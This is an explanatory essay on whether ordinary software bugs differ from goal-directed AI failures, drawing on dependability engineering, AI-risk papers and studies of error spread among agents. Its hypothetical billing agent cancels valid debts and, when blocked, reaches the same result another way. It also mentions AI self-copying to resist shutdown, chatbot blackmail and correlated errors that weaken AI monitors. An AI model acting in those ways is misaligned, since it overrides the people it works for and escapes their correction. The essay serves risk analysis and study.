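# Whether ordinary software bugs differ in kind from goal-directed AI failures

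## Software bugs, agents and objectives

A software bug is a defect that makes a program behave differently from how its makers intended. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether past bugs are any guide to another kind of failure, in which an AI system competently pursues an outcome its makers did not want. Some hold that the effects of ordinary errors stay limited because no goal directs them. Others answer that this limit would not apply to a capable system with a mistaken goal, because the system would direct its actions towards that goal.

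A company runs a billing program that reads customer records every night and sends out invoices. One night a record arrives with the date 2026-13-04. The program has no rule for a thirteenth month, so it stops with an error message, and four hundred invoices do not go out. In the morning a programmer reads the message, adds a check for impossible dates and restarts the run.

Another company gives its billing to an AI agent that can read the accounts, write emails and change records. A manager types "clear the overdue list", meaning that the agent should get customers to pay. The agent instead starts cancelling valid debts, which shortens the list. Partway through, the accounting system blocks further cancellations. The agent tries the other functions it can access and finds that moving a due date into next year also takes a customer off the list.

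### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on aircraft controls, reactor protection and similar systems have precise terms for what happened to the billing program. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) aimed to record the minimum on which the various specialties agree. They distinguish failures, errors and faults, which everyday speech runs together. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or presumed cause of an error. "Bug" is an informal word for a fault.

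In the billing program, the fault is the missing check. It may have been dormant in the code for years until the bad record activated it. The error is the meaningless date that the program now holds in memory. That wrong value produces others, and when they affect the service users receive, the result is a failure, in this case the four hundred missing invoices. If another program was due to print those invoices, the failure is an external fault for that program and can lead to errors and a failure there too.

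Many errors never cause a failure. A later step may overwrite the wrong value, the program may never need it, or a duplicate component may supply the right one. Avižienis and colleagues remark that it is hard to build a system with no redundancy, so some of this protection exists by accident.

The same vocabulary can describe the billing agent, though a little less easily. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's intended function, which the written specification only describes. A system can therefore meet its specification and still fail, in which case the specification contains the fault. "Clear the overdue list" is a good example because it leaves out how the manager wanted the list cleared. People may recognise such a fault only afterwards, from its consequences, and may even dispute whether a failure occurred. However, classifying the problem as a specification fault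 leaves open whether anything inside the system was selecting the harmful method. The taxonomy does sort human-made faults by objective, but only by whether the developers or the people interacting with the system meant harm.

### Systematic failures and chance failures

Software does not wear out as a bearing does. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, contrasts wear and tear, which occurs randomly in time, with systematic faults such as design mistakes, which make a system fail on some particular combination of inputs or in some particular environment. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the official vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the term as a failure that has a deterministic link to its cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation.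 Replacing the billing program with a fresh copy would not help, because the copy would lack the same check.

A software bug destroyed the European rocket Ariane 5 on its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996. Two navigation units ran in parallel, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. Nearly 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the software attempted an unprotected conversion of a number too large for the target format. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor on any such exception, so both units shut down almost simultaneously, and the rocket veered off its path and broke up. The engineers had carried over the routine responsible from Ariane 4, though it had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the shutdown rule to a culture of preparing only for random hardware failures. A backup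 unit helps with those because two sound parts rarely wear out at the same moment, but two copies of one program fail together whenever the same bad number reaches both.

Software failures are still unpredictable. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the usual contrast between "random" and "systematic" very misleading, because it suggests that probability does not apply to software. A program that has failed on a given input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, but nobody knows when such an input will next turn up. In data that Littlewood reproduces from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults were so hard to trigger that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Other failures look random only because they depend on conditions that are difficult to observe, such as what another program on the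 same computer was doing at the time.

Engineers do assign probabilities to systematic failures, and the randomness comes from which inputs arrive. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that survives 4,602 test demands without a failure. If its true failure probability were one in a thousand per demand, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power 4,602, or about 1 percent. The tester can therefore claim with 99 percent confidence that the true probability is lower than one in a thousand. The claim holds only if the tests would have detected every failure and the test inputs occurred with the same frequencies as in real use.

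### Agents, objectives and optimization

Optimizing means choosing among options by score. Suppose that forty customers are on the overdue list and that the billing agent scores each option by how many names it expects the option to remove by Friday. Reminder emails might remove six, phone calls fifteen, changing the due dates thirty-eight, and cancelling the debts all forty. The agent therefore chooses to cancel the debts. If the accounting system then withdraws permission to do so, the only effect on the calculation is that the expected score of cancelling drops to zero, and the same rule now selects changing the due dates.

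Here, an agent is a system that chooses actions by their expected effect on some outcome or score, called its objective. An ideal agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected score, $\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$, where $U$ is the score. Real systems only approximate this.

Many things reliably bring about an outcome without choosing anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow as well as any valve could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, so it is a product of optimization but does not optimize anything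 itself.

It is less settled what must happen inside a system for it to count as an agent. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that search internally through possible outputs or plans using an explicitly represented objective. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a looser standard for "agentic planning", defined as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. A system qualifies if it does something close enough to this for predictions based on that description to work. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, meets this standard, while thermostats and forest fires do not. Carlsmith leaves open whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, qualifies, and adds that similarity to human planning is a matter of degree.

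Under these definitions, a harm is unoptimized if no process searched for it or for the path that led to it. The invoices stopped when the thirteenth month arrived, and no process had searched for a date that would stop them. The crash is therefore an undirected error, one whose harmful effects no process selects or steers towards. The agent that cancelled the debts did not search for the company's loss itself, because its score did not include the lost money. But it did search for a short list and a way to get one, and the way it found caused the loss. This is a goal-directed failure, meaning harm that arises because an agent competently pursues an outcome, or uses a means, that its makers did not want.

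Some real incidents involve both an ordinary bug and optimization toward an objective. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) recounts that OpenAI, while training its early language model GPT-2, accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, the score by which training judges a model's output. The reversal was an undirected mistake, like other ordinary bugs, but training then optimized the model for the reversed score while the researchers slept. The resulting model wrote fluent and maximally offensive text, whereas a random defect might have been expected to produce gibberish.

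### How developers build an AI agent

Developers start from a language model, a program with a very large number of parameters that are adjusted in training until the model predicts text well. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) group the methods for getting such a model to use tools into three kinds: describing the tools in its instructions, training it on examples of tool use, and rewarding it for using tools well. In practice, developers combine these. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on one such model, describes including records of tool use in early training, followed by agent-specific training and then reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The developers had first tried training on hard reasoning problems alone. That version did substantially worse than a rival model on most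 tests of agent work, and adding the tool-use records closed much of the gap.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes the usual practice as rewarding an agent for a correct final answer or success at the task, after many turns of interaction. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains agents to operate Atlassian's business software, which is close to the billing agent's work. A short program computes the reward by checking the order of the agent's commands and the values in them.

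Rewarding a model during training does not directly set its objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, in training mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training record would look the same in either case. If it has learned to seek red things, then in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, it may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. A billing agent could learn to seek short lists of unpaid bills in the same way, if the lists in training got shorter only when customers paid.

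Once trained, the agent works step by step. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on agents for research in cosmology, writes each step as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{C}_{t-1})$$

The action $a_t$ is drawn at random from a probability distribution $\pi$. The probability of each action depends on what the agent is supposed to achieve ($\mathcal{G}$), which tools it can use ($\mathcal{T}$) and what information the model has when it chooses ($\mathcal{C}_{t-1}$). Because of this randomness, the same instruction on the same accounts could lead to reminder emails on Monday and cancelled debts on Tuesday. The same input always produces the same failure in the billing program, but not always in the agent.

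### Kind, degree or no relevant difference

Does the difference between the two billing cases matter when people use past software failures to judge the risk from AI agents?

Some argue that ordinary software bugs and goal-directed AI failures differ in kind. Carlsmith contrasts the damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown, which is passive even when it is large, with agents that actively work to gain and keep power over their surroundings. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up but does not try to prevent its removal. On this view, we can learn little about competent agents with bad objectives from even a long record of software crashes.

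The difference may instead be one of degree. Systems vary in how far ahead they plan, how many routes they can take to an outcome and how long they continue after a refusal. If these vary smoothly, no line separates a program with a bug from an agent with a mistaken objective, and the record of past software bugs is still a guide, but a less reliable one as systems become more capable.

The remaining answer is that there is no difference that matters. The billing agent had a careless instruction and more access than it needed, and engineers have long experience with both problems. Avižienis and colleagues' category of specification faults covers the instruction, and tighter permissions would limit the access. Grey and Segerie recommend similar practices for AI accidents, including layered defences, safety testing and staged release, though they put AI systems that pursue the wrong goals in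 a separate category.

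## The argument that honest errors stay local

Carlsmith grants that AI systems that do not seek power may do a lot of harm, but argues that the power they already have limits what they can do. Unlike power-seeking agents, they will not try to hold on to that power when people move to stop them. It is therefore much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it destroyed humanity's long-term potential. "Power" here means anything that helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, such as money, computing resources or control of machinery.

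A plane crash fits this description well. The fire burns out and investigators reach the wreckage. A second plane of the same design may crash for the same reason, but the first wreck doesn't hide that reason from them.

Other accidents fit the argument less well. Carlsmith says in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses resemble power-seeking AI more closely than nuclear contamination does, because they are highly adapted to copying themselves, though they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Carlsmith later adds that the harm is contained when a bridge fails or a rocket explodes, but an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory can spread quickly and become harder to contain. Such threats leave much less room for learning by trial and error. Carlsmith argues that a building storing a virus capable of killing nearly everyone should be able to withstand a nuclear attack,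 even though a bridge need not.

A computer virus has no model of the world and makes no plans. It copies itself because its author wrote it to do so. Damage can therefore spread even when the program causing it has no goal of its own.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) make the same contrast with oil spills in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. Spills are hard to clean up but do not resist containment, whereas an AI system with its own goals might make backup copies of itself in case people deactivated some of them. Their discussion of power-seeking draws heavily on another essay by Carlsmith, as they acknowledge, so it is not independent support.

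### Mistakes and misalignment at Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) contains a separate version of the argument. It describes the AI company Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that matches or exceeds all but the top 1 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper sorts the risks into four areas. Misuse is harm that a user intends. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. A mistake is a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm without the system knowing that it would. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

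The paper's example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, causing a power outage. Google DeepMind (2025) called this category "accidents" when it announced the paper.

The distinction depends on what it means for a system to know something, and Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly. They count a harm as misalignment if it happens for "intrinsic" reasons, meaning factors in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse. The system need not be able to put these factors into words, as long as researchers could, in principle, predict them from its internal activity. "Extrinsic" reasons lie in the system's surroundings. For example, if an AI system makes a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody has told it about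 the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

The billing agent that cancelled valid debts could have been misaligned or mistaken. If its training had rewarded short lists regardless of how they were achieved, the reason for the cancellations would be inside the system, and this would be misalignment. If the agent would have chased the payments had anyone told it that the company still expected the money, the missing fact was outside the system, and the cancellations were a mistake. In both cases the agent searched competently for a way to shorten the list, so a mistake in DeepMind's sense can come from an agent that is optimizing for a goal.

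Conversely, Shah and colleagues count a loan system that is biased against a minority group as misaligned, although it may have no plan. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a misaligned system, without reference to knowledge, as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. One of its examples is an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user. An estimate of the danger from "mistakes" therefore does not necessarily apply to bugs.

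### Why DeepMind expects mistakes to do less harm

Shah and colleagues expect mistakes to be significantly less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, and leave them out of the rest of their plan. Their main reason is that a mistake involves no adversary. Testing and other standard safety engineering have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well for AI mistakes. Defences that people build against deliberate attack should also be strong enough to prevent harm from mistakes.

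This last step is weaker than it looks, because many defences against attackers check who is giving a command. A grid operator's login system may keep out every intruder and still accept the order that overloads the line, because the agent has permission to give it. A defence that examined the order itself would do better. Shah and colleagues propose treating a possibly misaligned AI system as an untrusted insider and monitoring what it does, which could also catch some mistakes.

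They also caution that human mistakes have rarely caused severe harm partly because so few events would count as severe, which they define as large enough to significantly harm humanity. Grey and Segerie set a similar threshold, classing a regional power outage as a local risk and reserving "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. Few people have ever been able to do that much damage by mistake. The rarity of such mistakes is therefore weaker evidence that safety engineering works than it first appears, and it is weaker still for systems that can affect more of the world than any one person has been able to.

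Shah and colleagues list four ways to reduce the risk from mistakes further:

- **Make AI systems more capable**, since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information.
- **Keep them out of extreme situations**, as when American and Chinese leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **Use a "shield"**, a separate system that checks that each action is safe before it takes effect. An AI system for cooling data centres had one to keep temperatures and other conditions within safe limits.
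- **Deploy in stages**, moving to higher stakes only as engineers find and fix problems, as with self-driving cars.

Greater capability, unlike the other items on this list, can reduce one kind of danger while increasing another. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes between the dangers of incompetence and those of misdirected competence, and notes that people worried about an AI takeover may object to some proposals because those proposals make AI systems more competent. A better model of the grid would help the agent avoid overloading a weak line, but it would also help an agent with a bad objective find the line whose loss would do the most damage.

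### The five premises

Put together, these writers' reasons and the assumptions behind them give what can be called the locality argument:

1. An undirected error has no preferred direction. Nothing steers it towards the places where it would do the most damage.
2. Its effects therefore fade as they spread.
3. Safeguards that stop most errors therefore stop nearly all of the harm.
4. The failing system does not resist repair.
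5. The failing system's power does not grow.

The conclusion is that people notice the failure and fix it before it becomes catastrophic.

None of these writers sets out all five. Carlsmith supplies the conclusion and the points about repair and power, while Shah and colleagues rely most on safeguards. The first two premises are needed because contamination could spread far without trying to, which is easy to miss.

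Carlsmith's version of the argument does not depend on errors being random. Carlsmith worries least about systems that do not seek power, and such a system can fail in exactly the same way every time, as the billing program does. Evidence that AI errors are consistent would therefore count against the first three premises but leave Carlsmith's reasoning largely intact.

Carlsmith's distinction also differs from the one between undirected errors and goal-directed failures. Carlsmith calls unintended behaviour "misaligned" when it results from problems with a system's objectives, and treats power-seeking as an especially dangerous form of misaligned behaviour. The billing agent had a bad objective, but it used only functions it already had. If it would also have let the manager switch it off, it belongs with the plane crash on Carlsmith's account, even though it got past a safeguard in a way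 that no crashing program would.

### Effects that spread without a goal

DeepMind's power grid example is a good test of whether the effects of an undirected error must fade. Suppose three parallel lines carry 90 megawatts each into a city, and each can safely carry 120. The agent does not know that one line is in poor condition, and that line burns out. The full 270 megawatts now divides between the other two, putting 135 on each. This exceeds their limit, so protective switches disconnect both and the whole city loses power.

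The agent was not trying to cause a blackout. It will let engineers take over the controls, and it has gained no power since that morning. The premises about repair and power both hold, but the effects still spread from one line to three.

If each line had been carrying 75 megawatts, the other two would carry 112.5 each after the first burned out, and the lights would stay on. The agent and its error would be the same, and only the spare capacity would differ. Whether a failure fades depends on how many further failures each one causes, and that depends on the network. The absence of a preferred direction does not settle it, because the extra load ended up on the lines with the least room for it even though nothing steered it there.

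The protective switches also worked as their makers intended, disconnecting lines to keep them from burning. No component was "trying" to cause the blackout, and only one was faulty. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that an AI system can behave just as people want and still contribute to harm through its interactions with institutions and other systems.

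The premise about safeguards also has a gap, because stopping most errors doesn't always prevent most of the harm. Suppose that out of a thousand errors, 999 would cost €100 each and one would cost €10 million. If safeguards stop 999 of them, and the one they miss is equally likely to be any of the thousand, they will prevent 99.9 percent of the harm on average. But if they miss the €10 million error, they will prevent only about 1 percent of the harm.

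Safeguards may miss the worst errors even when nothing is searching for gaps in them. Engineers write checks for the failures they have seen or can imagine, and the most damaging failures are often ones that nobody has seen. The backup unit on Ariane 5, for example, could not protect against an error that both units shared.

### Power already granted

A simple bound shows what the premises about repair and power contribute. Let $h$ be the most harm a system can do per hour with the access it has, and let $T$ be the number of hours before people stop it. Then

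$$\text{harm before the system stops} \le h \times T$$

If the system's power does not grow, $h$ stays the same. If the system does not resist repair, it does not lengthen $T$. Neither premise is a reason to think that $h$ or $T$ was small to begin with. The bound also leaves out harm that occurs after the system stops, which may be most of the harm when a failure spreads.

The limit that an agent's existing power places on the damage it can do is reassuring only when that power is small. If the billing agent can cancel at most €20,000 of debts an hour and an accountant notices after eight hours, the company has lost track of no more than €160,000 and can probably restore most of the records. An agent that runs a national power grid could cut off hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks within minutes, without seeking any control beyond what its operators gave it.

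The people who deploy AI systems decide how much power to give them, and they have reasons to keep increasing it. Shah and colleagues expect the potential harm from mistakes to rise significantly as AI systems become more agentic, since more of their outputs will affect the real world directly. They add that such systems may lack context that a human would have. For instance, medical staff often pass on important information by talking, and an AI system that reads only the digital records will miss it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies may feel compelled to hand over more tasks to AI systems to keep up with their competitors.

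Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how people could lose control without a struggle for power. People gradually hand over control to groups of AI systems, which start to behave in unintended ways only years or decades later. By then, people may be unable to retake control of the automated operations. This makes it less reassuring that a failing system will not resist repair. The grid agent may accept a shutdown order immediately, but if no one still knows how to run the grid by hand, shutting the agent down causes a blackout.

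Shah and colleagues at DeepMind suggest banning AI systems from such positions, and think that only in a few kinds of work could a handful of actions do severe harm when nobody intends it. They may well be right, but this is a claim about how much power people will give AI systems, and the fact that the errors are undirected does not support it. Shah and colleagues expect restraint to be weakest in military uses, where competition could lead to deployment despite the risks.

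### Noticing and repairing

Carlsmith would probably reply that the grid case supports the original point. A national blackout would be obvious, and engineers could disconnect the agent without resistance and restore the supply. Many people might have died by then, but humanity would still control its future. Carlsmith claimed only that the harm is "more easily limited" when a system does not seek power, and an agent that hid its activities or copied itself to other computers would clearly be harder to deal with than this one.

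Carlsmith's account of correction supports this reply. After a serious incident, companies might recall products, governments pass laws, and countries make agreements. Nuclear accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in the United States and elsewhere, which Carlsmith thinks plausibly did more harm than good. Carlsmith expects such responses even to AI systems that seek power. Responding should be easier when the system is not working against the response.

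The reply is convincing for failures that are sudden, visible and recoverable, and the grid failure is probably all three. It is less convincing when the damage becomes irreversible before anyone notices. Shah and colleagues consider severe harm from a mistake most plausible in two settings, military use and scientific research. In research, an AI system might develop a harmful technology without realizing the danger, such as "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. If such an organism escaped, switching off the system that designed it would not contain it. Scientists have already warned about mirror life, but they might not identify the next such danger in advance.

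People can also notice a slow harm for decades without fixing it. Carlsmith gives the example of climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to discuss it at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem remains unsolved. Carlsmith warns that, similarly, early signs of power-seeking AI might not be enough to prompt a solution, though he notes that harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source. But emissions continue because many people and companies benefit from the activities that produce them, not because carbon dioxide seeks power or resists removal. A flawed AI system that was cheap and useful could stay in use because people benefit from it too.

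DeepMind's low estimate for mistakes does not cover such cases. DeepMind limits mistakes to a "short sequence of outputs" to separate them from structural risks, whose causes develop over long enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract them. If a grid agent wore out its lines a little faster every year through decisions that each looked reasonable at the time, its behavior might not count as a mistake.

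## Whether errors without a goal die out

In the power grid example, the same mistake spread when the lines were heavily loaded and stopped at one line when they were not. A simple model from probability theory, the branching process, shows why.

### The reproduction number

Suppose that each error causes $m$ further errors on average. This average is the reproduction number. One error leads to $m$ errors in the next round, $m^2$ in the round after that, and so on. If $m$ is below 1, the expected total, counting the first error, is

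$$1 + m + m^2 + m^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

If each wrong entry in a company's accounts leads to an average of $m = 0.8$ further wrong entries, one initial error produces an expected total of 5, including the first. If $m$ rises to 0.98, an increase of less than a quarter, the expected total rises tenfold to 50.

At $m = 1$ every cascade still ends, but cascade sizes have a heavy tail, with the probability of exactly $n$ errors falling roughly as $n^{-3/2}$. If the number of further errors each error causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of many independent and individually unlikely events, then about 8 percent of cascades exceed 100 errors and about 0.8 percent exceed 10,000. Under the same assumption, at $m = 0.8$ only about one cascade in 700 exceeds 100 errors, and practically none reach 10,000.

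Above 1, some cascades would never end in an unlimited system. Let $q$ be the probability that a cascade dies out. For this to happen, every error that the first one causes must start a cascade that also dies out. With Poisson numbers, this gives

$$q = e^{-m(1-q)}$$

For $m = 1.5$ the solution is about 0.42, so about 58 percent of cascades go on forever, though in a real system these cascades slow down when few undamaged parts are left. The other 42 percent die out by chance, usually early. It is therefore risky to infer a low $m$ from a few harmless errors, since even at $m = 1.5$, three errors in a row would all die out about 7 percent of the time.

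Engineers have applied the same mathematics to blackouts. *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) describes a model by Dobson and colleagues in which a disturbance adds a little load to each of $N$ power lines. Each line that fails adds $\lambda/N$ to the load on every surviving line. If the lines' spare capacities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an extra load of $\lambda/N$ overloads about $\lambda$ of the $N$ lines, so $\lambda$ corresponds to $m$. In a very large network, the blackout sizes follow a branching process, and the heavy tail appears at $\lambda = 1$. Real grids are much less uniform than the model assumes.

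These equations have no term for intent. The value of $m$ depends on how tightly the parts of a system are coupled and how many errors people or safeguards catch as they spread. A saboteur could raise it by picking the power line whose loss would do the most damage, but an honest mistake on a heavily loaded grid can also have an $m$ above 1. Claiming that errors burn out means claiming that $m$ is below 1, which someone has to check for each system.

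For most software, $m$ is probably below 1 most of the time. As Avižienis and colleagues noted, later steps often overwrite a wrong value or never use it. People would also soon stop using an accounting system in which every small error grew into a large one. But this evidence comes from the conditions under which people have run these systems, and $m$ can change quickly when conditions do. In the grid example, a 20 percent increase in load raised the number of further failures from zero to two.

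### Errors passed between cooperating agents

Developers now often have several AI agents work on one task, with each agent's output becoming part of another's input. An agent that receives a false claim may correct it, ignore it or build on it.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this much as epidemiologists model a disease. In each round of messages, an agent that relies on a false claim has a probability $\beta$ of passing it to each agent that reads its output, and a probability $\delta$ of dropping it. A third number, $\rho$, summarizes who reads whom. For five agents that all read one another, it is 4. The claim spreads at first if

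$$\beta\rho > \delta$$

or, in other words, if $\beta\rho/\delta$ is above 1. This ratio works like a reproduction number. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to a decentralized group, they found values of 0.37 for $\beta$ and 0.025 for $\delta$. With five such agents the ratio would be about 59.

The criterion can miss a cascade that would eventually die out but reaches the final answer of a short chain first. If agents work in a strict one-way chain, $\rho$ is zero because no message comes back to an earlier agent. The model then predicts no sustained growth, and each agent can pass the claim to at most one other. But if each passes it on with a probability of 0.92, the value Xie and colleagues fitted to their chain, the claim will travel through five agents about 72 percent of the time.

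The researchers tested how far a single error would spread in six popular frameworks for building groups of agents. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some groups where one agent's job was to review the work.

This result probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake would spread, since agents have good reason to trust their instructions. The spread also depended heavily on where the error started. In two frameworks where a central agent directs the others, an error that started with the central agent infected the whole group, while the infection rate for an error that started with a worker was 10 percent in one framework and 16 percent in the other.

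Xie and colleagues also inserted false claims as ordinary messages, with nothing to make them persuasive. These mostly died out. In one framework, 47 percent of runs on rule-based calculation problems ended with the claim in the final result, but elsewhere fewer than one run in eight did. When the researchers reworded the claims to sound official, they spread in most runs in five of the six frameworks. The researchers had chosen that wording for its effect, so these errors were directed, and in this study they spread much more often than the undirected ones.

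*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared matched runs of the same task, one with an added error and one without, using six ways of connecting agents and three Qwen models. Accuracy fell further when all the agents received the same error than when only one did.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which set-ups would be most susceptible. They measured how strongly each agent responded to errors in its input and combined these measurements along the connections between agents. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured susceptibility (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for an ordinary regression. This supports treating the spread of errors as a property of the agents and their connections, which engineers can measure and change. When the researchers gave retrieved evidence to the agent their method picked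 out, accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average.

Some published figures for "error amplification" do not measure $m$. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents working independently amplify errors 17.2 times, while groups with a central coordinator amplify them 4.4 times. The researchers estimated these figures from extra work in the agents' logs and did not count the errors that one agent passed to another. The independent agents did not even exchange messages. The comparison still suggests that a coordinator catches many errors before they reach the final answer.

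### One fault in many places

The formula $1/(1-m)$ assumes that a cascade starts with one error. If the same error starts in $k$ places at once, the expected total is

$$\frac{k}{1-m}$$

A failure can be very large even if it doesn't spread. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The update was live for 78 minutes and crashed more than eight million devices, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The computers failed together because they had all received the same file. One crash did not cause another, so $m$ was close to zero.

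Withdrawing the file did not restart the machines that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that on 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines connected to the company's service was about 99 percent of what it had been before the update.

### Programs written separately

One way to avoid such a failure is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

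In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. After each version passed a required 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. On two of those tests, eight versions failed.

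Several programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not quite true when a computer rounds the numbers. Others checked only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Knight and Leveson offer two possible explanations for shared errors besides flaws in the specification, which they consider unlikely here. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so many people get them wrong. Or programmers may make many unique mistakes but catch most of them in testing, leaving the common ones behind. If the second explanation is right, ordinary debugging makes the remaining errors less random.

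The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming is useless. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) judged that minor differences in how people develop the software would do little to prevent shared failures.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They varied the agent system, the language model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more versions then failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions had failed independently. In the most common mistake, many programs enclosed three points with the circle that passes through all three, though a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

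Voting still helped. Single versions failed 387 times on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. One bad program, which two good ones could easily outvote, failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the single versions' failures. The worst group of three failed 419 times, which is also the number of tests on which at least two programs failed together within each of the three programming languages, so voting had removed the unusual failures but not the shared ones.

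### Whether language models make the same mistakes

A company might use one language model to check another in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. In the first, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent that would have resulted from choosing at random among the wrong options. In the second, covering 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

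Random choice is a weak baseline because people and models both choose some wrong options more often than others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a legal question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

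More capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues found this even after accounting for models that share a developer or a design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same for 130 models using a different measure. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance, so their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy explains. Among models of similar accuracy from different developers, the remaining similarity rose with capability. Harder questions increased it only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The best current models are far more capable than those in either study, and if the trend has continued, they share even more of their mistakes.

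How much does this weaken a group of models that check one another's work? In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

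Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that two models wrongly accept, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors (a different quantity from the $\rho$ in the model of agent groups). They will both accept a share of

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

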